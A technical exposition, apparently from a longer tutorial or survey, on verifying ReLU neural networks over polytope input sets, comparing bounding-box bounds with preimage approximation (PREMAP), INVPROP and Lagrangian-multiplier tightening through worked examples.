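A polytope can also fill very little of its box when there are only two inputs. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, and their readings differ by at most δ. The possible inputs form the band |x₁ − x₂| ≤ δ, which contains both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so its bounding box is the whole unit square. The part outside the band consists of two right triangles with legs of length 1 − δ. Their total area is (1 − δ)², and the band therefore fills

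1 − (1 − δ)² = 2δ − δ²

of the square, or about 0.02 for δ = 0.01. As δ shrinks, this share tends to zero, which illustrates the remark by Yarbrough and colleagues that the tightest box can be arbitrarily larger than the region inside it. With five such pairs of sensors, the polytope has ten inputs and fills about three billionths of its box.

### Why direction matters more than volume

A polytope can fill little of its bounding box without causing a problem, as long as the box extends no further than the polytope in any direction in which the network's output falls. The table compares the ranges of some linear functions over a polytope and over its bounding box. The octagon is regular, with its sides at distance 1 from the centre and four of them parallel to the axes.

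| Input polytope | Share of the box | Function | Range over the polytope | Range over the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band, δ = 0.01 | 2% | x₁ + x₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Band, δ = 0.01 | 2% | x₁ − x₂ | −0.01 to 0.01 | −1 to 1 |
| Simplex, 10 inputs | 0.00003% | x₁ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Simplex, 10 inputs | 0.00003% | x₁ + … + x₁₀ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 10 |
| Octagon | 83% | x₁ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Octagon | 83% | (x₁ + x₂)/√2 | −1 to 1 | −1.41 to 1.41 |

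The box gives the exact range of any function of a single input, because each of its intervals is exactly the range of that input on the polytope. For functions of several inputs, how much the box widens the range depends on the signs and sizes of the coefficients. For the band, the box gives the exact range of the sum of the two inputs but makes the range of their difference 100 times wider. The octagon fills most of its box, but the box still makes its range in the diagonal direction 41% wider.

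The minimum of aᵀx over the simplex is the most negative coefficient, or 0 if none is negative. Over the simplex's bounding box, the cube, the minimum is the sum of all the negative coefficients. Using the box therefore loses nothing if at most one coefficient is negative.

Changing the sign of one weight in the running example has the same effect. If z = x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, then ReLU(z) is largest at (1, 0) on both the triangle and the square. The minimum of f is 0.1 on both sets, so verifying over the box proves the claim even though half of the box lies outside the triangle.

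The spacecraft benchmark, which Chan and Mitra (2017) introduced in *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission*, contains an example of each kind. Yarbrough and colleagues verify one claim for each of the eight sides of the velocity octagon:

f = aᵀv̇ + 19.2(aᵀv − 3.049) < 0.

Here v is the craft's velocity, v̇ is its acceleration, and a is the unit vector perpendicular to the side. When the velocity is on that side of the octagon, aᵀv = 3.049 and the bracket is zero, so the claim requires the craft to slow down in direction a. The verifier must show that f is negative, so it needs an upper bound on f, and a box that is too large can make this bound too high.

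Yarbrough and colleagues obtain the same maximum from the box as from the polytope when a side is parallel to an axis. When the side is diagonal, the maximum of the linear bound is +23.1 over the box and −0.82 over the polytope, so only the polytope bound proves the claim immediately.

Most of this gap comes from the term with the factor 19.2. Inside the octagon, aᵀv is at most 3.049 and the term is never positive. But the box around the octagon has a corner at v = (3.049, 3.049), where aᵀv is about 4.31 and the term is about 24.2. The proof over the box fails because the box includes this corner, where the craft is moving at 4.31 metres per minute, well above the limit of 3.3.

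### What a proportion over the box implies for the polytope

A claim about every input carries over from C to I, but a claim about a proportion of inputs does not. Zhang and colleagues write (I, O, p) for the quantitative property that f maps at least a proportion p of the volume of I into O. Call an input good if f maps it into O and bad otherwise, and suppose a share q of the box is good. The bad inputs then have volume (1 − q)·vol(C). At worst they all lie in I, so

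good share of I ≥ 1 − (1 − q)·vol(C)/vol(I).

The right-hand side increases with q, so the inequality still holds if the verifier knows only a lower bound on q.

In the running example, the bad inputs are those with x₁ + x₂ > 1.1. In the unit square they form a right triangle with legs of length 0.9 and area 0.405, so q = 0.595. The square has twice the area of the input triangle, so the inequality guarantees that at least 1 − 2 × 0.405 = 0.19 of the input triangle is good. The true share is 1, because all the bad inputs lie outside the input triangle.

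No better bound can be derived from q and the two volumes alone. If h(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 0.9 replaces f, the output is negative where x₁ + x₂ < 0.9. This region again has area 0.405, so q is still 0.595, but all the bad inputs now lie inside the triangle, and its good share is exactly 0.19. Reporting q itself as the proportion for I would therefore be unsound.

A low q also does not refute a quantitative property over I. With p = 0.9, the running example fails on the square, where only 59.5% of the inputs are good, but holds on the triangle. To refute the property, the verifier needs an upper bound on the good share of I that is below p. The volumes give the bound q·vol(C)/vol(I), which is 1.19 here and so rules nothing out.

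The inequality can prove much less about a polytope that fills little of the box. In the parking example, Zhang and colleagues prove that the network classifies at least 95.2% of the first lot's square correctly. If the polytope were the half of the square below its diagonal, this result would guarantee that the network classifies at least 90.4% of that half correctly. In one of their aircraft examples, at least 90.8% of a box is good, which guarantees nothing for a polytope that fills less than 9.2% of the box.

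Proving that 90% of a simplex is good requires q, the good fraction of the box, to be at least 0.95 in two input dimensions and about 0.9992 in five. In ten dimensions, the bad part can be at most 28 billionths of the box, so the verifier must prove the claim for almost the whole box.

### When the box is enough

A box larger than the input set can still prove a claim that holds by a large enough margin. Let m be the minimum of f on I and r the largest distance from any point of C to the nearest point of I, and suppose f changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then f is at least m − Lr everywhere on C. In the running example, the point of the square furthest from the triangle is (1, 1), at a distance of about 0.71, and f falls by at most √2 ≈ 1.41 per unit of distance. Using the box can therefore lower the minimum by at most 1, and here it lowers it by exactly 1, from 0.1 to −0.9. If the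 constant 0.6 in f were 1.5 or more, the box would prove the claim. For constants from 0.5 up to but not including 1.5, the claim is true on the triangle but false on the square. In a larger network, the margin also has to cover the error of the linear relaxation.

The box may also be enough if the sides of the polytope are nearly parallel to the axes. Rotating an axis-aligned square by an angle θ widens its bounding box by a factor of |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is 1.08 at 5 degrees and 1.41 at 45 degrees. Long, thin sets are more sensitive to rotation. A strip of length 1 and width 0.01, tilted by 5 degrees from the horizontal, has a bounding box almost ten times as high as the strip is wide.

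Small errors can add up when a verifier repeatedly replaces a set with a box, as happens in control problems, where the states after one time step are the inputs to the next. For example, suppose a system rotates a square by 45 degrees at every step. The true set keeps its size, but if the verifier puts a box around the result of each step and uses that box as the next input, the box is 32 times as wide after ten steps. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), which computes the states from which a system can reach a given target, describes the same buildup of error.

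One way to reduce the loss is to change the shape of the sets. *ReachLipBnB* (2022) uses rectangles rotated to fit the set of reachable states. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026), which deals with differential equations, covers the final set with many small boxes that stay within a chosen distance of it. Another way is to avoid the intermediate sets. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) treats all the time steps together as one network, so errors don't pass from one set to the next.

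Even when none of these conditions holds, the box is a reasonable first attempt because bounds over it can be computed without linear programs. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) likewise begins by bounding the input domain, for instance with a box. If the verifier proves the claim or finds a counterexample inside I, it can stop. Otherwise, it can keep its bounds for the hidden neurons and the output, which also hold on I, and add the inequalities to them.

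## Adding the half-space constraints to the preimage

A verifier can add the inequalities of I back without computing new bounds on the network. Its linear bounds over the box C already give inequalities that only good inputs satisfy. Combining these with the inequalities of I gives a polytope that contains only good inputs of I. Zhang and colleagues present their preimage method mainly for boxes and describe this step in an appendix.

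The method verifies quantitative properties (I, O, p), which include the ordinary claim that f(x) ∈ O for every x in I. A ReLU network is continuous and O is closed, so if one input in I maps outside O, all inputs close enough to it do too. If I has full dimension, these inputs have positive volume within I, so the proportion of I that maps into O is below 1. Proving the property with p = 1 therefore proves the ordinary claim.

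### Under-approximating the preimage over a box

Suppose for now that I is itself the box C, and that O is given by K linear inequalities. The algorithm appends each of them to the network as a linear layer with output gᵢ, as described earlier, and computes a linear lower bound gᵢ⁻ on gᵢ over C. The first under-approximation of the preimage is the polytope

T = {x ∈ C : gᵢ⁻(x) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, K}.

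In the parking example, the first lot's score has to be at least as high as each of the other three, so K = 3. Over the first lot's square, the bounds give

−3.79x₁ + x₂ + 2.65 ≥ 0,

0.34x₁ − x₂ + 0.60 ≥ 0,

−1.11x₁ − x₂ + 1.99 ≥ 0.

The last inequality cuts nothing off that the others leave, and T is a quadrilateral that covers about 60% of the square. (Zhang and colleagues print the second constant as −0.60, but then no point of the square would satisfy the inequality. A figure in *PREMAP* has +0.60.)

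The algorithm then tries to enlarge T by adjusting the slopes α of the ReLUs' lower lines. Most verifiers choose slopes that raise the minimum of the final bound, but here the aim is a larger volume. The algorithm samples points x¹, …, xᴺ uniformly from the box, and the share of them that lie in T is an estimate of T's share of the box. This kind of estimate from random points is called a Monte Carlo estimate. A count of points has no useful gradient, since a small change in α usually leaves it unchanged. The algorithm therefore maximises a smooth substitute,

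Σⱼ σ(−log Σᵢ exp(−gᵢ⁻(xʲ))),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) rises from 0 to 1. The expression inside σ approximates the smallest of the K bounds at xʲ, and xʲ lies in T exactly when the smallest bound is nonnegative. A point far inside T adds almost 1 to the sum, and a point far outside adds almost 0.

Splitting enlarges the under-approximation further. The algorithm keeps a list of regions, each with its own polytope, and at each step splits the region with the largest gap between the estimated volume of the preimage and the volume of the polytope. When it splits on an input, it tries halving each input's interval and keeps the split that gives the largest total volume. When it splits on a neuron's state, it chooses the neuron that divides the sampled points most evenly. The regions do not overlap, so the polytopes don't either, and their volumes can be added. The user can stop the algorithm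 at any time and still have a valid under-approximation.

To verify (I, O, p), the algorithm keeps splitting until the estimated total volume reaches p·vol(I), and only then computes the exact volume of every polytope, which takes much more computation. If the exact total also reaches p·vol(I), the property holds. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps splitting.

### The extension to a general polytope

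Now let I = {x : Ax ≤ b} be any polytope and C a box that contains it. Zhang and colleagues compute the linear bounds over C as before and make two changes. They add the inequalities of I to every polytope, so that

T = {x ∈ C : gᵢ⁻(x) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, K, and Ax ≤ b},

and they add the same inequalities whenever the algorithm estimates or computes a volume. The volume of the preimage, for example, becomes the volume of the good inputs in I. The total is then compared with p·vol(I), as the definition of the property requires.

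If the input set in the parking example were the half of the square below the diagonal, the extra inequality would be x₂ ≤ x₁. Adding it would reduce the area of the quadrilateral from 0.60 to 0.33. Half of the square has area 0.5, so the first polytope would be a proof that at least 66% of this input set is good.

In the running example, the lower bound over the unit square, 0.6 − 0.75(x₁ + x₂), is nonnegative when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.8. The first polytope is therefore a triangle with area 0.32. It lies inside the input triangle, which has area 0.5, so the proven proportion is 0.32/0.5 = 0.64.

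Splitting the only ReLU completes the proof. Where the ReLU is off, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 and f(x) = 0.6, so f is nonnegative on the whole region, which has area 0.125. Where the ReLU is on, f(x) = 1.1 − x₁ − x₂. The polytope there has the constraints x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.1 from the network and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 from I, and its area is 0.375. The two areas sum to 0.5, which is the area of the triangle, so the proportion is 1 and f is nonnegative on the whole triangle.

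The added inequalities can also make some old ones redundant. Since I lies inside C, the sides of C no longer cut anything off T, so a program can drop them before computing an exact volume. In a smaller region produced by splitting, it has to keep the sides that the splits created.

### What goes wrong without the inequalities of I

A program that computes polytopes over C but omits the inequalities of I also counts good inputs outside I. The table compares the correct result for the running example with the result of this mistake. The first column lists the regions used in each row.

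| Regions | Correct volume | Correct proportion | Volume without I's inequalities | Divided by vol(I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit square | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Two halves, split at x₁ = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| As above, with the left half split at x₂ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.595 | 1.19 |
| Two parts, split by the ReLU | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.595 | 1.19 |

The first polytope happens to lie inside the triangle, so the mistake does not affect the result there. After one halving, the faulty program would report that all inputs are good, when the bounds prove this for only 90% of them. After the ReLU split, it would return 0.595/0.5 = 1.19, which is impossible for a proportion.

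The program would accept the claim in the running example, which is true, but it would also accept a false claim if g(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 replaced f. The good inputs are then those with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5. They cover an area of 0.375 in the triangle, whose total area is 0.5, so the true proportion is 0.75. In the square they cover an area of 0.875, so the program would compute 0.875/0.5 = 1.75 and return "true" for p = 0.9, although the property fails.

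A check for proportions above 1 would catch these cases but miss others. If g(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1.2, every good input lies outside the triangle, so the true proportion is 0. The good part of the square has area 0.32, so the faulty program would report 0.64, which passes the check.

### Soundness and completeness

Suppose the algorithm has divided C into polytopes P₁, …, Pₖ that overlap only on their boundaries, and that the linear bounds for each Pⱼ hold throughout Pⱼ. Let Tⱼ be the set of points in Pⱼ that satisfy Ax ≤ b and gᵢ⁻(x) ≥ 0 for every i.

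Every x in Tⱼ lies in I because Ax ≤ b, and is good because gᵢ(x) ≥ gᵢ⁻(x) ≥ 0 for every i. The Tⱼ overlap only on boundaries, which have no volume, so the sum of their volumes is at most the volume of all good inputs in I. The property therefore holds whenever the exact sum is at least p·vol(I), so the algorithm is sound.

This argument doesn't require C to contain I. If C missed a corner of I, the algorithm wouldn't count the good inputs there and would underestimate the proportion, which is safe. But the volume of I must still be correct. If a program misses a vertex of I and computes both the box and vol(I) from the incomplete list of vertices, it divides by too small a volume and may accept a false property.

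Completeness does require C to contain I. Suppose the algorithm splits every unstable neuron until each one has a fixed state in each region. The relaxation then has no error, so gᵢ⁻ = gᵢ on Pⱼ, and Tⱼ contains every good input of I in Pⱼ. Because the regions cover C, and C contains I, the polytopes together contain every good input of I. Their total volume equals the good volume of I, and comparing it with p·vol(I) decides whether the property holds. With n ReLUs, this can take up to 2ⁿ − 1 splits, and the algorithm returns "unknown" if it reaches its iteration limit first.

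The final comparison must use exact volumes, but the pseudocode of Zhang and colleagues computes the exact volume only when the estimate reaches p·vol(I). If the estimate falls short and every neuron has already been split, it returns "false". In the running example, the polytopes fill the whole triangle after the ReLU split, so the property holds with p = 1. But an estimate from 10,000 random points in the square falls below the true area of 0.5 almost half the time, and the algorithm would then reject a true claim. Computing the exact volume before returning "false" fixes this.

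Splitting neurons in an arbitrary order also needs care, because the two parts may not be polytopes. A neuron beyond the first hidden layer is a linear function of the input only where the neurons before it have fixed states. Elsewhere, the boundary between on and off can bend. Zhang and colleagues suggest approximating this boundary with linear bounds on the neuron's value z. If z⁻(x) ≤ z ≤ z⁺(x), the neuron is certainly on where z⁻(x) ≥ 0 and certainly off where z⁺(x) ≤ 0. The safe choice is to use these two polytopes and leave the strip between them uncovered until the earlier neurons have fixed states.

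*PREMAP* instead allows any linear function between z⁻ and z⁺ as the dividing plane. This keeps the polytopes disjoint, but it can put an input on the wrong side. For example, suppose an input with z = −0.2 falls on the side where the algorithm treats the neuron as on, and the output is −0.1 − ReLU(z). The true output is −0.1, but replacing ReLU(z) with z gives 0.1, so the algorithm would count an input that violates the property as satisfying it.

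### Over-approximations

Linear upper bounds gᵢ⁺(x) ≥ gᵢ(x) give a set that contains every good input of I:

U = {x ∈ C : gᵢ⁺(x) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, K, and Ax ≤ b}.

If x is a good input of I, then gᵢ⁺(x) ≥ gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i, so x is in U. Here the box must contain I, because otherwise U would miss any good inputs outside the box. The algorithm now chooses the slopes α that make U as small as possible and splits the region where U exceeds the preimage by the most.

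*PREMAP* rules out over-approximations for quantitative verification because they can contain bad inputs. An over-approximation U therefore cannot prove a property, but it can refute one if vol(U) < p·vol(I), because the good inputs of I then have less volume than the property requires. The algorithm doesn't use this test and returns "false" only after it has split every neuron.

In the running example, suppose the constant in f is 0.3 instead of 0.6, so that f(x) = 0.3 − ReLU(z). The lower bound over the square is 0.3 − 0.75(x₁ + x₂), which proves that at least 16% of the triangle is good. For the upper bound, replacing ReLU(z) with its lower line αz gives

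f(x) ≤ 0.3 − α(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5).

With α = 1, this is nonnegative only where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.8, so at most 64% of the triangle is good, which disproves the property with p = 0.9 without a split. With α = 0, U would be the whole triangle, so we could not use it to disprove the property.

### The extension in later versions

*PREMAP* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) keeps the extension and defines it as the intersection of I with the preimage over C. It covers both under- and over-approximations. Its quantitative verification algorithm now estimates vol(I) and the volume of the polytopes instead of computing them exactly, and returns "true" when the estimated polytope volume is at least p times the estimate of vol(I).

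The polytopes still contain only good inputs, but a "true" from this version is no longer a proof, because the volume estimates can be wrong. The soundness proof in *PREMAP* assumes that the algorithm compares exact volumes. If I is very thin and both estimates come from points in the box, all of the points may lie outside I. Both estimates are then zero, the condition 0 ≥ p·0 holds, and the algorithm accepts any property. Restoring the exact volumes makes the proof valid again.

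Kwiatkowska and three new co-authors developed the method further in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. Their formulation also allows a polyhedral input domain and requires x ∈ I in both the under- and the over-approximation. Their algorithm samples from I rather than from the box. They add confidence intervals for the volumes, so the user at least knows how far an estimate may be off.

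Every input set in the published tests of quantitative verification was a box, so none of the tests used the extension. Zhang and colleagues needed two polytopes and just under a second to prove the 95.2% for the parking network, and six polytopes and 5.6 seconds to prove the 90.8% for the aircraft network. *PREMAP* also reports tests of a controller that balances a pole on a cart, which took 12 seconds to reach 90%, and one that lands a spacecraft on the moon, which took 429 seconds.

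These times compare well with the roughly 50 minutes per parking lot that an exact method took to compute the whole preimage. But they do not show how the method performs when I fills only a small part of its bounding box.

### Sampling when the polytope is thin

The algorithm relies on random points for many of its decisions, and Zhang and colleagues draw 10,000 of them from the box. They chose this number by trying different sample sizes on the pole-balancing controller. With fewer points, the algorithm needed more polytopes to cover the same share of the preimage, and adding more points helped only slightly.

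All the points are useful when the input set is a box, but when it is a simplex in d dimensions, only one in d! falls inside it. Of 10,000 points, about 5,000 land in the simplex in two dimensions, 83 in five and 2 in seven. In ten dimensions the expected number is 0.003, so a run would almost certainly have no points in the simplex.

The first effect is on the choice of which region to split. If no point lies in I, the estimated volumes of the preimage and of the polytope are both zero in every region, so they can't guide the choice. Zhang and colleagues compared random choice with choice by estimated volume on their own benchmarks. The algorithm produced 246 polytopes on average and ran for 243 seconds when it chose regions at random, compared with 52 polytopes and 60 seconds when it chose by estimated volume.

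The estimates improve once the regions fit I more closely. About 99% of the ten-dimensional simplex lies in the box where every input is at most 0.5. This box has 1/1,024 of the cube's volume, so about 3 of 10,000 points drawn from it would land in the simplex. But the algorithm has to make ten splits to reach this box and choose them without guidance.

The optimisation of α has a different problem. The appendix on general polytopes does not change the smooth sum that the algorithm maximises, and in this sum a point outside I counts as much as a point inside it. The best slopes for the box may be useless for I. For example, let

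g(x) = |x₁ + x₂ − 0.8| − 0.2.

A network can compute |x₁ + x₂ − 0.8| − 0.2 with one ReLU, since |t| = 2·ReLU(t) − t. Replacing ReLU(t) with αt gives the lower bound (2α − 1)(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8) − 0.2. With α = 1, the bound is nonnegative where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. This region covers half of the square but only the slanted edge of the triangle, so the proven proportion of the triangle is 0. With α = 0, the bound is nonnegative where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.6, which is 18% of the square and 36% of the triangle. The better choice is therefore α = 1 when the proportion is measured on points from the square, and α = 0 when it is measured on points from the triangle.

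Bad samples do not make the algorithm unsound as long as exact volumes decide the verdict. A poor choice of region or slope gives smaller polytopes, but every point in them is still a good input of I. However, if the estimated volume stays at zero, it never reaches p·vol(I), so the algorithm never computes the exact volume, even if that volume would prove the property.

### Sampling inside the polytope

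The obvious remedy is to draw the points from I. Drawing them from the box and discarding those outside I is too slow when I fills little of the box. For the ten-dimensional simplex, keeping 10,000 points would take about 36 billion draws.

We can sample a simplex directly by drawing d random numbers between 0 and 1 and sorting them. They divide the interval into d + 1 gaps, and the first d gaps are the coordinates of a uniformly distributed point in the simplex. For example, 0.7 and 0.2 give the gaps 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the point in the triangle is (0.2, 0.5). This inverts the change of variables that gave the volume 1/d!. Using all d + 1 gaps as weights for the vertices gives a uniform point in a simplex of any shape.

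A program that computes exact volumes by cutting I into simplices can use this method for any polytope. It picks a simplex at random, with probability proportional to its volume, and then a random point inside that simplex. When I has too many vertices for this, the program can use hit-and-run sampling, which needs only the inequalities. It starts at a point x inside I and picks a random direction v. The inequalities determine the interval of t for which x + tv stays in I, and a random t from this interval gives the next point. From (1/3, 1/3) in the triangle, moving parallel to the x₁-axis, t can range from −1/3 to 1/3. Over many steps, the distribution of the points approaches the uniform distribution on I. But successive points lie close together, so the program has to take many steps between the points it keeps, especially when I is long and thin.

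The same methods apply after a split, because the part of I inside each new region is again a polytope. When *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* splits a neuron, it reuses the region's samples by dividing them between the two new regions, and the algorithm can then draw more points where too few remain.

Sampling points inside I also simplifies the estimates. The fraction of these points that lies in the polytopes directly estimates the proven proportion, so vol(I) and vol(C) are not needed. With 10,000 independent points, the standard error is at most 0.005 in any number of dimensions.

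If a statistical answer is enough, there is little reason to construct polytopes, because the program can run the network on the sampled points and count the good ones. If less than 90% of I were good, the probability that at least 92% of 10,000 independent points would be good is at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. The polytopes are worth the extra computation when the user wants a proof or an explicit description of inputs that are certainly good.

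### What the added inequalities do not improve

Adding the inequalities of I to T removes the part of T outside I but does not move the boundary gᵢ⁻(x) = 0. The algorithm still computes gᵢ⁻ from intermediate bounds that hold on the whole box.

In the running example, this explains the whole difference between the first proportion, 0.64, and the true one. Over the square, z goes up to 1.5, and the upper line for the ReLU is 0.75(x₁ + x₂). Over the triangle, z is at most 0.5, and the upper line would be 0.5(x₁ + x₂). The lower bound would then be 0.6 − 0.5(x₁ + x₂), which is at least 0.1 on the triangle, so the first polytope would be the whole triangle and the algorithm would not need to split.

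Loose intermediate bounds can also make the algorithm split neurons unnecessarily. A neuron with value x₁ + x₂ − 1.2 is unstable over the square but always off in the triangle. If the algorithm splits it, the region where the neuron is on contains no point of I.

When *PREMAP* splits a neuron, it adds the resulting linear constraint to the bound with a Lagrange multiplier, a nonnegative weight that it optimises together with α. On images of handwritten digits in which every pixel could change by up to 0.09, this raised the share of the preimage that the polytopes covered from 16.5% to 75.1%. PREMAP does not do the same with the inequalities of I, although they are simpler because they are linear in the input from the start.

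### Bounding the preimage from outside with INVPROP

INVPROP (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) computes a set that contains the preimage and uses the output constraints to tighten the intermediate bounds. To prove a claim, a verifier can enclose the inputs that violate it and check that the enclosure does not intersect I.

The running example shows why this helps. Suppose x is a point of the square with f(x) ≤ 0. For any multiplier γ ≥ 0, the product γf(x) is at most 0, so adding it to z cannot increase z:

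z ≥ z + γf(x) ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 + γ(0.6 − 0.75(x₁ + x₂)).

With γ = 4/3, the terms in x₁ + x₂ cancel, and z ≥ 0.3. The neuron is therefore on at every such point, so the relaxation is exact there and f(x) = 1.1 − x₁ − x₂. Every such point must then satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.1, but x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 on the triangle, so the claim holds. The verifier has proved it without splitting, although the bounds still come from the square.

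This proof uses the inequality of I only at the end. The verifier could also use it earlier, because an inequality aᵀx ≤ b can have its own multiplier μ ≥ 0. The term μ(aᵀx − b) is at most 0 on I, so the verifier can add it to the lower bound on z in the same way as γf(x). This term is already linear in the input, so it needs no relaxation.

If some inputs in I are bad, the verifier can still bound their volume. It runs INVPROP once for each of the K output inequalities, enclosing the inputs that violate it, and intersects each enclosure Bᵢ with I. The enclosures may overlap, so their volumes may count some inputs twice, but this only makes the result more cautious:

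good share of I ≥ 1 − Σᵢ vol(Bᵢ ∩ I)/vol(I).

If INVPROP tightens the intermediate bounds of every layer, its computation grows quadratically with the number of layers, while PREMAP's grows linearly. In the tests in *PREMAP*, INVPROP produced slightly tighter over-approximations for the parking network in less time. They averaged 1.06 times the volume of the true preimage and took 0.8 seconds, compared with 1.08 times and 1.1 seconds for PREMAP.

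On larger networks, PREMAP was much faster. For the pole-balancing controller, INVPROP again found the tighter over-approximation, at 1.12 times the true volume compared with PREMAP's 1.24, but it took 225 seconds rather than 6. For a controller that steers one aircraft into formation with another, INVPROP's under-approximation covered 44% of the preimage after 361 seconds, while PREMAP's covered 77% after 13 seconds. Zhang and her co-authors attribute the difference to how PREMAP chooses regions and splits, and they suggest combining this method with INVPROP's tighter bounds.

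## Using the half-space constraints when bounds are computed

Adding the inequalities of I to a polytope cannot tighten linear bounds that the verifier has already computed for the whole box. To get tighter bounds, the verifier has to use the inequalities while it computes them. For the final bound, it can minimise aᵀx + c over I instead of over the box. For the intermediate bounds, it can minimise each hidden neuron's linear lower bound and maximise its linear upper bound over I, which narrows the interval from l to u.

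### The running example at three levels

The crudest method uses only the box. As shown earlier, the linear bound over the unit square is f(x) ≥ 0.6 − 0.75(x₁ + x₂), and its minimum over the square is −0.9.

The second method keeps the same linear bound but minimises it over the triangle, where x₁ + x₂ is at most 1. The minimum is −0.15, which is much better but still negative. This minimum is exact, so no solver can improve it. The remaining error comes from the ReLU's upper line, which equals 0.75 on the triangle's slanted edge, where the ReLU is only 0.5.

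The third method also computes the intermediate bounds over the triangle. With z ≤ 0.5 instead of z ≤ 1.5, the linear bound becomes 0.6 − 0.5(x₁ + x₂), as in the previous section. Its minimum over the triangle is 0.1, which proves the claim without a split.

| Intermediate bounds from | Linear lower bound on f | Minimum over the square | Minimum over the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square (z ≤ 1.5) | 0.6 − 0.75(x₁ + x₂) | −0.9 | −0.15 |
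| The triangle (z ≤ 0.5) | 0.6 − 0.5(x₁ + x₂) | −0.4 | 0.1 |

Tightening only the intermediate bounds gives −0.4, so this proof needs the inequality in both places. The tighter linear bound is valid only on the triangle, so the verifier must not use it for the rest of the square. At (1, 1), for example, the bound equals −0.4 but f is −0.9.

Both steps minimise a linear function over I, which is an LP with one variable per input. The LP relaxation of a whole network is far larger because it also has variables for every neuron. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) lists that larger LP as the alternative to back-substitution, the lighter method that most verifiers use. These verifiers give each activation function exactly two linear constraints, one above and one below, as *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026)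 explains. Back-substitution then leaves a single linear function of the input, which makes the small LP possible.

Solving two small LPs for every hidden neuron still takes considerable time in total, but when the input set I has only one inequality besides the sides of the box, a short formula can replace the LP solver.

### One inequality

Suppose the verifier wants the minimum of aᵀx + c over the points of the box that satisfy gᵀx + h ≤ 0. As in the INVPROP example, the verifier can add β(gᵀx + h) to the function for any β ≥ 0, because this product is never positive where the inequality holds:

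aᵀx + c ≥ (a + βg)ᵀx + c + βh.

The right-hand side is linear in x, and the verifier can minimise it over the whole box with the box formula. This gives the lower bound

D(β) = (a + βg)ᵀx̂ − Σⱼ |(a + βg)ⱼ|εⱼ + c + βh.

Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, and the verifier looks for the β that gives the highest. This maximisation over a single number is the Lagrangian dual of the LP, which minimises over n inputs under a constraint.

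In the running example, the box has centre (0.5, 0.5) and radii 0.5. The linear bound has a = (−0.75, −0.75) and c = 0.6, and the inequality x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ 0 has g = (1, 1) and h = −1. Therefore

D(β) = (β − 0.75) − |β − 0.75| + 0.6 − β.

At β = 0, D = −0.75 − 0.75 + 0.6 = −0.9, the minimum over the square. At β = 0.75, the first two terms vanish and D = 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15, the minimum over the triangle. This value of β maximizes D, which equals β − 0.9 for β below 0.75 and 0.6 − β above it.

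The same formula tightens the neuron's upper bound. To bound z from above, the verifier computes a lower bound on −z = 0.5 − x₁ − x₂ and negates it. With a = (−1, −1) and c = 0.5, the best multiplier is β = 1, where D(1) = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so z ≤ 0.5. The verifier recomputes the linear bound on f with this value and applies the formula again, which gives a best multiplier of 0.5 and a bound of 0.1.

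### Finding the best multiplier

D changes slope only at the breakpoints β = −aⱼ/gⱼ, where a coefficient aⱼ + βgⱼ changes sign. Each input has at most one breakpoint. Between neighbouring breakpoints, the same corner of the box minimises (a + βg)ᵀx, and the slope of D is gᵀx + h at that corner. If the slope is positive, the corner violates the inequality and β should increase. When β passes input j's breakpoint, xⱼ jumps from one end of its interval to the other, and the slope drops by 2|gⱼ|εⱼ. The best β is where the slope first stops being positive, or 0 if the slope isn't positive to begin with.

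In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the inputs lie in the box −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2, −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 and must satisfy the constraint x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0. A hidden neuron has the value z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, which is at most 5 on the box. To find its maximum under the constraint, the verifier minimises −z₂ = −5x₁ + x₂ + 7. The breakpoints are 1/7 for x₂ and 5 for x₁.

| Multiplier β | Minimising corner | Slope of D |
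|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/7 | (2, −2) | 22 |
| 1/7 to 5 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Above 5 | (−1, 1) | −2 |

The slope changes sign at β = 5, where D = 3, so z₂ is at most −3. The neuron is off wherever the constraint holds, so its ReLU needs no relaxation there. (The paper lists the size of the first slope as 24, but the arithmetic gives 22. This doesn't affect the result.)

The same calculation can be read as moving from the corner (2, −2) to a point that satisfies the constraint while increasing −z₂ as little as possible. At the corner, −z₂ has its lowest value, −5, but the constraint is violated by 22. Raising x₂ by one unit reduces the violation by 7 and increases −z₂ by 1, while lowering x₁ by one unit reduces the violation by 1 and increases −z₂ by 5. The increases in −z₂ per unit of violation removed are therefore 1/7 and 5, which are the breakpoints. Since x₂ has the smaller rate, it moves first,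 all the way from −2 to 1, which removes 21 of the 22 units. Lowering x₁ from 2 to 1 removes the last unit. At the resulting point, (1, 1), −z₂ has risen by 3 + 5 = 8, from −5 to 3.

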